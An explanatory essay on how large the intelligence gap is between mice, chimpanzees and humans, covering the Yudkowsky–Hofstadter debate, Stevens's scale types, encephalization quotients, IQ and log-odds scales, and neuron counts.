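# How large is the gap in intelligence between humans and other primates? Log scales and the comparison with body size

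## Two pictures of where mice, chimpanzees and people stand

Psychologists, biologists and, more recently, forecasters of artificial intelligence have tried to say how far human intelligence stands above that of other animals. Almost everyone agrees that a chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse and a person is cleverer than a chimpanzee, but they disagree about the size of the gaps. Some writers hold that all people, from the least able to Albert Einstein, stand close together and far above the chimpanzee. Others hold that people differ so much that an average person may be nearer to a chimpanzee, or even to a mouse, than to Einstein. They disagree partly about facts, such as what apes can do and how widely people vary, and partly about measurement, because there is no agreed unit for differences in intelligence.

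### Yudkowsky's diagram and Hofstadter's objection

The best-known statement of the view that people stand close together in intelligence is a drawing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. He used it in his lectures and posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The drawing has two horizontal lines. The first runs from "village idiot" at the left to "Einstein" at the right, and shows how intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other people. On the second, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit towards the left, and the line continues to the right. The chimpanzee stands well apart from the two humans, who almost touch.

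His argument rests on "brain-design-distance". Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He described any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's. He added that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. On this account, the everyday line from village idiot to Einstein looks long only because people spend their lives looking at that short stretch of the scale.

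The list of brain parts supports Yudkowsky's picture less than it seems to. A reader commenting on the post at Overcoming Bias remarked that a mouse has all three parts as well, so by that measure Einstein and the mouse are also near neighbours in the space of brain designs. Yudkowsky's picture needs a finer measure of design, on which chimpanzees fall far from people and people fall close to each other, and he did not supply one. Another commenter accepted the order of the points but asked about the spacing, and whether Einstein was 20% smarter than the commenter, three times smarter or ten times smarter. Each answer would be correct on some scale of intelligence.

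Yudkowsky had already heard the opposite view at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a later text of the essay on the site Read the Sequences, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, looked at the diagram and said that it seemed wrong to him, adding, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky also credits Carl Shulman, a fellow writer on advanced AI, with noticing that some academics seem to picture a similar scale, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human and college professor evenly spaced and Einstein far along.

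Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a "cultural gap". He had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, and he placed minds like those on the right-hand side of the line, though he conceded that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. But this addresses a different point, because a vast amount of room above Einstein would shrink every gap on the left in proportion to the whole line without changing the gaps' sizes relative to one another. Hofstadter could have accepted the planet-sized computer and still placed the village idiot nearer to the chimpanzee than to Einstein.

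Yudkowsky reports no reasons from Hofstadter, but some of Yudkowsky's readers offered their own. One defined intelligence as the general ability to learn, understand things and solve problems. This reader argued that, by that standard, Einstein could solve many times more problems than the village idiot, and that a scale of intelligence should be based on performance rather than anatomy.

Anna Salamon, another commenter, pointed out that the two camps were using different scales. A graph could show how much design effort it takes to build a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. She thought chimpanzees were obviously further from people than people are from each other in design effort, since the genetic differences took far longer to evolve, but she found this less obvious for accomplishment. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much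 as his critics supposed. He also distrusted accomplishment as a measure, because anyone who counts how many times a mind has invented general relativity can make the gap between Einstein and everybody else as large as they like. And if one of two identical Einsteins went to a lunatic asylum while the other kept doing physics, the historical record would make the free one look much more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted to rank whatever produces the accomplishments instead.

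Brain mass and neuron count are input measures, which describe what a mind consists of. Test scores and discoveries are output measures, which describe what a mind achieves. Suppose two people each have a 1,400-gram brain, and one solves 5 problems out of 50 while the other solves 45. They are equal on the input measure but differ on the output measure by 40 problems, or a factor of nine. Yudkowsky's argument from brain design starts from inputs, while Hofstadter's defenders were thinking of outputs.

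The width of the human range is the distance between the least and the most able healthy adults on a stated measure. Forecasters of AI cared about it because, as *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains, it bears on how long machines will take to go from economically useful to dangerous. A machine might go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a day if the two are very close together, or take decades if they are far apart.

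### Grace's reply and Alexander's zoological IQ

The view of Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, is closer to Hofstadter's. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the human range seems large relative to the space below it when measured by performance on tasks people care about, even though human brains are extremely similar. The evidence includes some kinds of work in which the best people perform many times better than mediocre ones, and the slow progress of game-playing programs. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to surpassing Garry Kasparov, as Grace recounts in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). AI Impacts admits that no general measure of performance covers all possible minds, and instead uses the rough spectrum people have in mind when they call an animal clever.

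Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, also disputes the inference from similar brains to a narrow range of intelligence. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already has nearly all the design of a fast one, so an afternoon's repair can make it fast. A home-made car that is almost as fast as the slowest rocket car lacks that design, so its builder would be wrong to infer from the rocket cars' similarity that a little more work would make it fast too. Clever people may likewise have fewer faults in the same design, in which case the small physical difference between a slow person and a quick one is little evidence of how hard it is to build the quick one from scratch. Her most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble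 a living one, although nobody infers from this that the two perform alike.

Her main candidate for the cause of these faults is harmful mutations. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes them, so people would vary in ability however easy or hard it was to design a better brain. This explanation also weakens her own side's case, because if the human range mostly reflects damage, its width is a poor guide to how long engineers will need to cross it. AI Impacts accepts that human variation alone implies little about the pace of AI. Her reply weakens the argument from brain design, but it does not by itself show that Einstein belongs far to the right.

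Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, found both sides persuasive and tried to reconcile them in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2017. He accepted that mutations might explain why people vary, but he thought this didn't solve the real puzzle of why an average person still seemed immeasurably further from a mouse than from Einstein. He wondered whether chess exaggerates human differences. Brains didn't evolve to play chess, so perhaps most people use theirs for it in a slow, roundabout way, while strong players use more of their brain's full capacity. Driving counted against this idea. It relies on the sort of seeing and steering that brains did evolve for, yet self-driving cars, as he saw them in 2017, had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

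So he tried supposing that Hofstadter's picture was right. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He invented these numbers to show that such a picture is consistent. The village idiot still scores more than twice as much as the chimpanzee, which fits the intuition that any healthy person is far cleverer than an ape. Human scores nevertheless span 150 points, because the most intelligent people are so far above other animals that mutations can lower a person's intelligence a great deal without reducing it to a chimpanzee's level.

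If something like this is true, most of the distance from zero to Einstein lies inside the human range. A machine that improves by four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, the average person after 25 and Einstein after 50, spending three quarters of that time in the human range. (Alexander puts the stretch from chimpanzee to Einstein at fifty years, but on his numbers it is 45.) He counted this as the good news. The bad news was that evolution had covered an enormous distance in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but then easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen, and to whales, whose sizes differ by more than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. He was not sure that he believed the idea, though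 he had little against it beyond a feeling that it could not possibly be true.

### Two questions and the units for answering them

The gap between humans and chimpanzees can be compared with the gap between chimpanzees and mice or with the range among humans, and writers on this subject often conflate the two comparisons. Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky, for example, contrasts an "immense" gap between mice and chimpanzees with a trivial one between the average person and Einstein, but leaves out the gap between chimpanzees and people.

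How far people stand above chimpanzees in intelligence and how much people differ from each other are separate questions. If the mouse scores 10, the chimpanzee 20 and every human between 190 and 200, then humans are at least 170 points above the chimpanzee but differ from each other by at most 10. If instead the mouse scores 10, the chimpanzee 80, the village idiot 85, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, then the chimpanzee is much closer to the average person than to the mouse, but people differ by up to 115 points. So we can't infer how much people vary from evidence that apes are more or less clever than we thought.

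It also matters how one counts. A difference comes from subtracting one score from another, and a ratio comes from dividing. The zoological IQ gives these results:

| Gap | Scores | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 10 to 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Chimpanzee to village idiot | 20 to 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Chimpanzee to average person | 20 to 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Village idiot to Einstein | 50 to 200 | 150 | 4 |

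The human range is nearly twice the gap between the chimpanzee and the average person when measured by difference, but slightly smaller than that gap when measured by ratio. The step from chimpanzee to average person is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee by either measure. The size of the "human-chimpanzee gap" also depends on which human is the end point. The chimpanzee is 30 points below the village idiot and 80 below the average person, and writers do not always say which gap they mean.

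On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The decibel scale for sound is an example. A 60-decibel sound has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel sound, although the number only doubles. Commenters at Overcoming Bias brought up decibels in 2008 and suggested that Yudkowsky's line was closer to a log scale and the academics' line closer to an ordinary one, though neither was clearly one or the other.

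An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one unit on a base-10 log scale. In Alexander's numbers, the steps from chimpanzee (20) to Einstein (200) and from mouse (10) to average person (100) are each one order of magnitude. The two steps are therefore the same length on a log scale, but on an ordinary scale the step to Einstein is twice as long.

Yudkowsky, Hofstadter and Alexander all drew or imagined intelligence as a single line, which some philosophers reject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that ability into one number, someone has to list tasks, weight them and combine the results, and another list that is about as reasonable may give a very different number. Although they mainly discuss AI,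 they also note that humans cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. A list of tasks that omits such abilities favours humans from the start.

This is a serious objection to any overall score, including the zoological IQ. It is a much weaker objection to comparisons on one stated measure, such as the number of neurons in a brain or the number of trials an animal needs to learn a task. People could be close together in number of neurons but far apart in number of scientific discoveries, in which case Yudkowsky's and Hofstadter's pictures would both be fair, but for different quantities.

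## How the choice of scale decides which gap is larger

People who agree on a measure may still disagree about which of two gaps on it is larger, because many scales don't support comparisons of gaps. The usual classification of scales comes from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who studied hearing. From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensations such as loudness could be measured, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they had begun. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) attributed the disagreement to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules leave people more or less free to change the numerals afterwards.

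### Stevens's four types of scale

A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels. An ordinal scale ranks things, an interval scale adds equal steps between values, and a ratio scale adds a true zero.

| Scale | Example | Changes that do no harm | What one can say about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one relabelling | Nothing |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Anything that keeps the order | Who ranks higher, but not by how much |
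| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Which difference is larger, and how many times larger |
| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | Which difference is larger and which ratio is larger |

A claim about the animals themselves has to stay true when we switch to any other equally legitimate scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which one is used.

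Suppose a scale gives a mouse 10, a chimpanzee 20 and a person 100. If the scale is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so 10, 90 and 100 would do just as well. The chimpanzee is closer to the mouse on the first set of numbers and closer to the person on the second, though nothing about the animals has changed. On an ordinal scale, it is therefore meaningless to say that the gap between chimpanzee and person is larger than the gap between mouse and chimpanzee.

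If the numbers 10, 20 and 100 are temperatures in Celsius, the gaps are 10 and 80 degrees. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 212, with gaps of 18 and 144. The upper gap is eight times the lower one on both scales. But 100 is five times 20, while 212 is only about three times 68, so ratios of values on an interval scale are meaningless. On a ratio scale, differences and ratios are both meaningful, but they can still disagree about which gap is larger, as they did for the zoological IQ.

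Stevens listed intelligence scales among his examples of ordinal scales. He thought psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, without needing to define zero intelligence. He also held that only ratio scales permit logarithms, so by his rules, putting ordinary intelligence scores on a log scale is uninformative.

### Two verdicts from the encephalization quotient

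The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. In a post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered it the closest real thing to his imaginary zoological IQ, and gave the mouse an EQ of 0.5, the chimpanzee 2.5 and the human 7.5. The gap between chimpanzee and human is larger than the gap between mouse and chimpanzee when measured by difference (5 units against 2), but smaller when measured by ratio (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). Alexander wrote that he didn't know which way to think about it.

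One of his readers proposed using logarithms, but these give the same result as ratios. The base-10 logarithms of 5 and 3 are 0.70 and 0.48, so the gap between mice and chimpanzees is still larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Another reader wondered whether each unit of EQ might stand for an order of magnitude. Chimpanzees would then be 100 times as clever as mice and humans 100,000 times as clever as chimpanzees, so the step to humans would be larger even by ratio.

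These readers could all use the same three numbers because EQ is a ratio scale of relative brain size but nobody has shown that it is a ratio scale of intelligence. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after every value is squared or cubed is not even an interval scale. EQ fails this test when it is used only to rank animals by intelligence, because squaring every value leaves the ranking unchanged.

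It is possible to work out exactly how much stretching reverses the verdict. Suppose that intelligence grows as EQ raised to some power p. The two gaps are equal when

7.5^p − 2.5^p = 2.5^p − 0.5^p

and dividing through by 2.5^p gives

3^p + 0.2^p = 2.

The solution is p ≈ 0.285. (Zero also solves the equation, but then every animal scores 1.) The equation contains only the ratios 3 and 1/5, so using a different unit for EQ would not change the solution.

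| Power p | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 50.00 | Chimpanzee to human |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | Chimpanzee to human |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.16 | Chimpanzee to human |
| 0.285 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Mouse to chimpanzee |

With the cube root of EQ, the step from chimpanzees to humans is slightly larger than the step from mice to chimpanzees. With the fourth root, it is slightly smaller. As the exponent p shrinks towards zero, the comparison approaches the one that logarithms give. On these figures, humans are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice only if p is above 0.285. The exponent can't be derived from EQ alone. It depends on how performance rises with EQ, and measuring that requires a defensible unit of performance.

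### Why IQ cannot place a chimpanzee

The IQ scale gets its equal steps from an assumption about the shape of a curve. Test makers traditionally rank people by their raw scores and then assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98% gets 130. Modern tests often use more elaborate statistical models, but their equal steps also depend on an assumption of this kind.

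The ranking doesn't require that particular spacing. One could replace IQ with a score that doubles every 15 points, so that 70, 100 and 130 become 0.25, 1 and 4, and everybody would keep the same rank. On the ordinary scale, 100 is midway between 70 and 130, but on the doubling scale the upper gap is four times the lower one. IQ also has no true zero. An IQ of 0 is a point 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

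In an online forum discussion about how intelligent orcas might be, participants tried to place chimpanzees on the human IQ distribution. One estimate put them 4.4 standard deviations below the human mean, or at an IQ of 34. Another participant thought this was too generous and guessed 6 to 12 standard deviations below, or an IQ between 10 and −80.

The larger estimates make little sense as ranks among humans, because few or no people would score that low. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 185,000 falls more than 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, which is some 44,000 people worldwide. About eight people fall more than 6 standard deviations below the mean. For 12 standard deviations, the curve predicts fewer than one person in 10^32, and far fewer than 10^32 people have ever lived. Even at 4.4 standard deviations the comparison is doubtful, because injuries and genetic disorders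 account for many of the very lowest scores, and the question here concerns healthy adults.

The participant who guessed 6 to 12 saw part of this difficulty and redefined the unit as the difference between an average person and someone one standard deviation above average. Counting how many of these units fit in the gap works if the unit stays the same size far below the people whose scores define it, but IQ doesn't guarantee that.

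On a scale of standard deviations, the answer to the wider dispute depends on these guesses. The human range is 6 standard deviations if we count people from 3 below the mean to 3 above. If chimpanzees are 4.4 below the mean, that range is wider than the gap between the average person and a chimpanzee, as Hofstadter's side holds. If chimpanzees are 12 below, the range is half as wide as the gap. On the doubling scale the guesses hardly matter, because the average person scores 1 and no chimpanzee can be more than 1 point below that, while a person 3 standard deviations above the mean scores 8, which is 7 points above the average.

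### Scales built from the odds of success

A log-odds scale at least gives its steps a practical meaning. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. In a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed for tests, a person's ability θ minus a question's difficulty b equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the person answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

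P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Arpad Elo's system for rating chess players has the same form, with an opponent in place of the question. A player rated A who meets a player rated B has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%.

Suppose mice open a certain puzzle box on 10% of attempts, chimpanzees on 50% and people on 99%. In percentage points the gaps are fairly similar, at 40 and 49. But the odds of success are 1 to 9 for mice, 1 to 1 for chimpanzees and 99 to 1 for people, so they increase by a factor of 9 from mice to chimpanzees and 99 from chimpanzees to people. That makes the second gap about twice as large as the first, both on Rasch's scale (4.6 units against 2.2) and in Elo points if we treat the box as an opponent (798 against 382).

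Making the box 2.2 units harder lowers the success rates to about 1%, 10% and 92%. The gaps become 9 and 82 percentage points, but in log-odds they are still 2.2 and 4.6. If Rasch's model is right, the log-odds gap between two solvers is the same on every task, and researchers can test this with a second box. If the gap changes, the two boxes don't measure one ability on one scale.

Using the logarithm is still a choice. We could describe the same solvers by their odds on the easier box, which are 1/9 for the mouse, 1 for the chimpanzee and 99 for people, and predict exactly the same successes. The step from chimpanzee to people would then be about 110 times as large as the step from mouse to chimpanzee, instead of twice as large.

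Grouping questions into a single task can also change the gap. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation. They point out that an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is much harder than a single addition but demands no more skill at arithmetic. Suppose one child gets 95% of single sums right and another gets 80%. Their odds of success differ by a factor of 4.75. If errors are independent, their chances of getting ten sums in a row right are about 60% and 11%, and the odds differ by a factor of about 12. The gap in log-odds has grown by about 60%, although neither child's skill at adding has changed.

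To put mice, chimpanzees and people on one log-odds scale, researchers would need tasks on which all of them sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If mice never succeed at a task, their odds are zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, which places them infinitely far below everybody else. An experimenter who sees no success in 1,000 attempts can only conclude that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which gives a minimum for the gap but no maximum. The same problem arises if people never fail. Guessing also complicates the comparison, since an animal that picks one of two cups at random is right half the time whatever its ability.

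A chess grandmaster would almost never lose to a beginner, so the two are compared through a chain of players in between, each of whom has close games with the next. A similar chain for animals could use easy tasks to compare mice with monkeys, and harder ones to compare monkeys with apes and apes with children and adults. Adding up the differences measured at each link would give a meaningful total only if every task drew on the same ability.

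### Whether there is one ability to measure

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is any such ability. Species have evolved strengths that suit their own ways of life, and skill at one kind of task is often a poor guide to skill at another, so ranking species on a single scale loses a great deal of information. They grant that skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with some wider set of abilities in humans, but a high IQ score from something that isn't human needn't indicate the same wider abilities. They also don't think a more elaborate formula would make the choice of weights any less arbitrary, even one that gives a low overall score to any creature that is very bad at an important kind of task.

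One can reply that a weighted sum can be useful without being the only correct one. No single basket of goods is the right one for measuring inflation, yet a price index helps people who buy roughly what is in the basket. Similarly, someone who wants to know how well different animals would do at a particular mix of jobs can weight the tasks to match that mix. If one animal does better than another on every task, it scores higher under any positive weights.

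This reply supports rankings better than it supports claims about the size of gaps. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for remembering places and 1 for learning from others, a chimpanzee scores 5 and 2, and a person scores 6 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 1, 3.5 and 8, so the step from chimpanzee to person (4.5) is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee (2.5). If memory for places gets 90% of the weight, the totals are 1, 4.7 and 6.4, and the step to the person is less than half the step from mouse to chimpanzee. The order stays the same whatever the weights, because the person beats the chimpanzee on both tasks and the chimpanzee beats the mouse on both. The weights here have the same effect as the exponent had on EQ. Among people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so two sensible sets of weights usually give similar results, but there is much less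 reason to expect this across species.

### Scales meant for every kind of mind

Some researchers have tried to build common scales anyway. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo compares the problem to measuring temperature. A medical thermometer can't measure the temperature of lava, much as an IQ test fails with a machine that can game it. But physicists can calibrate both a medical thermometer and a volcanologist's instrument to a single notion of temperature. Hernández-Orallo looks for a similar common notion for minds in information theory and computation, treating humans and other living things as particular cases. Ideally, the difficulty of a task would then be measured from the task itself and not from how many people fail it.

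Hernández-Orallo also helped develop the scales of Zhou and colleagues, which cover 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 on each scale, where 5 also covers anything harder. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A system's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. That figure would not change if other systems were added to the comparison, which is an advantage over a rank such as IQ.

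In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) trace some of the cognitive scales to research on animals, people and machines. The questions are all in text, though, and no animal has taken the test.

Zhou and colleagues describe these as ratio scales, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3, but the way they defined the levels doesn't support this. They started with the knowledge scale, whose levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate school. From figures on how many people complete each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, and they extended this rule of thumb to the other scales. By this rule, nearly everyone succeeds at level 1, one person in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

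Their more formal definition uses samples of 10^l people and sets a question's level at the highest l for which 95% of the samples contain at least one correct answer. They must mean the lowest l, because a bigger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer.

A level is thus a logarithm of how rare success is among people. Each step up makes success ten times rarer, but the zero does not follow from this rule, which would put ten successes per person at level 0. Zhou and colleagues define zero separately, as no demand at all. They also say that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, but this doesn't match their own curves. For a system with an ability of 4.3, log-odds are proportional to 4.3 minus the level, so they fall from 2.3 units at level 2 to 0.3 at level 4. They acknowledge that the written descriptions of the levels are only ordinal, and they justify treating the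 levels as more than ordinal partly by the custom of treating ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales.

The levels measure how few humans can solve a problem, so they can't show how far apart humans and apes are. A problem that every healthy adult but no chimpanzee can solve belongs at level 1 or below, and so does one that chimpanzees can solve and mice can't. Everything from mice to the least able healthy adult would therefore fit at the bottom of the scale, and differences among people would fill the rest. This result resembles Hofstadter's view but isn't evidence for it, because it follows from how the levels are defined.

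The rule of ten doesn't hold up well among people either. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, compared the levels with human results from school assessments, reasoning tests and other sources. Because these samples don't represent the world's population, they had language models estimate how everyone else would do. They checked this method by asking the models to predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. It worked well on reasoning tests, with typical errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the 0.83 or so for the subgroups' unadjusted scores.

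Subject to that caution, Romero and colleagues estimate that each step up a level makes success about 32 times rarer on the volume scale, which reflects how long a task takes, about 17 times rarer on the attention scale and about 5 times rarer on the knowledge scale. On the comprehension scale, the factor is close to 1. Going from level 1 to level 5 would therefore make success about a million times rarer for volume and about 680 times rarer for knowledge, but would make almost no difference for comprehension. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions at higher levels came out easier, probably because Romero and colleagues had so few examples at levels 3 and 4. They propose giving each scale its own factor so that a step would mean the same degree of rarity on every scale, though still only rarity among people.

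## Brain size and neuron numbers of mice, chimpanzees and humans

Brain mass and neuron counts are ratio scales, so they avoid some of the problems of test scores. But anyone who uses these input measures to compare mice, chimpanzees and humans still has to choose between differences and ratios, and to show that a heavier brain or more neurons go with more intelligence.

### Six brains

These are typical figures for adults of six species. A dash marks a missing count.

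| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 14 million | 71 million | 0.45 |
| Rhesus macaque | 88 g | 1.7 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 390 g | 7.4 billion | about 25 billion | 2.5 |
| Human | 1,350 g | 16.3 billion | 86 billion | 6.6 |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 257 billion | 1.3 |
| Sperm whale | 7,800 g | – | – | 0.5 |

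The elephant's brain mass and neuron counts come from one adult male, examined in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The counts for the mouse, the macaque and the human come from earlier work in the laboratory of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist. In 2016, Christine Collins and colleagues counted 3.7 billion cortical neurons in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's brain, and doubling that gives 7.4 billion for both hemispheres.

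The chimpanzee's total in the table, about 25 billion neurons, is an estimate made by scaling the human count down in proportion to brain mass. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which suggests about 29 billion for a great ape.

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons with the isotropic fractionator. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stain a protein that marks most neurons, count the nuclei in small samples and use those counts to estimate the total. In stereology, an older method, researchers count cells in a systematic sample of thin slices. The two methods agree well on the same tissue. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that they gave 658 million and 695 million neurons for a chimpanzee's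 primary visual cortex.

The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain. The mathematician Alain Goriely objected that the usual figure, 86 billion, is the average of only four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), he calculated that the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion. The men's brains were heavier, but that explains only part of the difference. Among the five women, the lightest brain (1,014 g) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 g) had 63 billion. Roberto Lent, who led the second group, still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

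*The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex alone, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. A widely used 2005 review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke gave 11.5 billion for people, 6.2 billion for chimpanzees and 11 billion for African elephants. Elephants have nearly as many cortical neurons as people in that review, but a third as many in Herculano-Houzel's count.

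### The gaps by subtraction and by division

| Measure | Mouse to chimpanzee, difference | Chimpanzee to human, difference | Mouse to chimpanzee, orders of magnitude | Chimpanzee to human, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 390 g | 960 g | 2.99 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, whole brain | 25 billion | 61 billion | 2.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, cortex | 7.4 billion | 8.9 billion | 2.72 | 0.34 |
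| EQ | 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

On all four measures, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees in absolute terms, but smaller on a log scale. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, and a human brain is about three and a half times as heavy as a chimpanzee's.

On a log scale, the result for brain mass and neurons hardly depends on whose figures are used. Doubling or halving a count moves it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the mouse–chimpanzee and chimpanzee–human gaps in cortical neurons differ by more than two. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* gives a mouse brain mass of 0.6 g, which shortens the mouse–chimpanzee gap in brain mass only from 2.99 to 2.81 orders of magnitude.

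The result by difference depends more on which counts are used. A mouse has almost no neurons compared with a chimpanzee, so the difference between chimpanzees and humans is the larger one only if humans have more than about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. Humans have 2.2 times as many in the table's cortical counts but 1.9 times as many in Roth and Dicke's figures, which make the difference between mice and chimpanzees larger. That difference is also larger with the lowest of the three human averages, 10.2 billion.

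Diminishing returns could also reverse the result, as they could with EQ. If performance rises with the square root of brain mass, the mouse scores 0.6, the chimpanzee 19.7 and the human 36.7. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is then 19.1 points, and the gap between chimpanzee and human is 17.0. The two gaps are equal when performance grows as brain mass to the power 0.55.

### Allometry and Jerison's formula

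A chimpanzee's body is about 2,300 times as heavy as a mouse's, and part of the difference in their brains goes with that. Allometry is the way one part or trait of an animal changes with body size. For brains, biologists usually write it as a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

With b = 2/3, an animal 27 times as heavy as another has a brain 9 times as heavy. The anthropology magazine Sapiens gives the example of a dachshund and a squirrel. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into

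log(brain mass) = log(a) + b × log(body mass),

so on a graph with log scales on both axes the species should lie along a straight line with slope b. One theory ties the brain to the body's surface area. Doubling an animal's length multiplies its surface by four and its mass by eight, and 8^(2/3) = 4, which gives a slope of about 0.67. Another theory starts from the energy that brains use and gives 0.75, as Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) explain in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*.

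Harry Jerison, the American researcher who defined the encephalization quotient, used the exponent 2/3. With masses in grams, his formula, which *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus* applies to cattle, is

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3).

To raise a number to the power 2/3, take its cube root and square it.

| Step | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 20 g | 46,000 g | 70,000 g |
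| Cube root | 2.71 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Square of the cube root | 7.37 | 1,284 | 1,698 |
| Expected brain (× 0.12) | 0.88 g | 154 g | 204 g |
| Actual brain | 0.4 g | 390 g | 1,350 g |
| EQ (actual ÷ expected) | 0.45 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

Alexander's figure for humans was 7.5, and body mass accounts for most of the difference. A person with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of 7.3 at 60 kg and 6.1 at 80 kg, so gaining weight lowers EQ even if the brain stays the same size. The effect is stronger in pigs. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* reports an EQ of 2.42 for day-old piglets, close to an adult chimpanzee's, and 0.38 for adult pigs.

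Human EQ also depends on the comparison group. It is about 7 relative to mammals in general but only 3 relative to other primates, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

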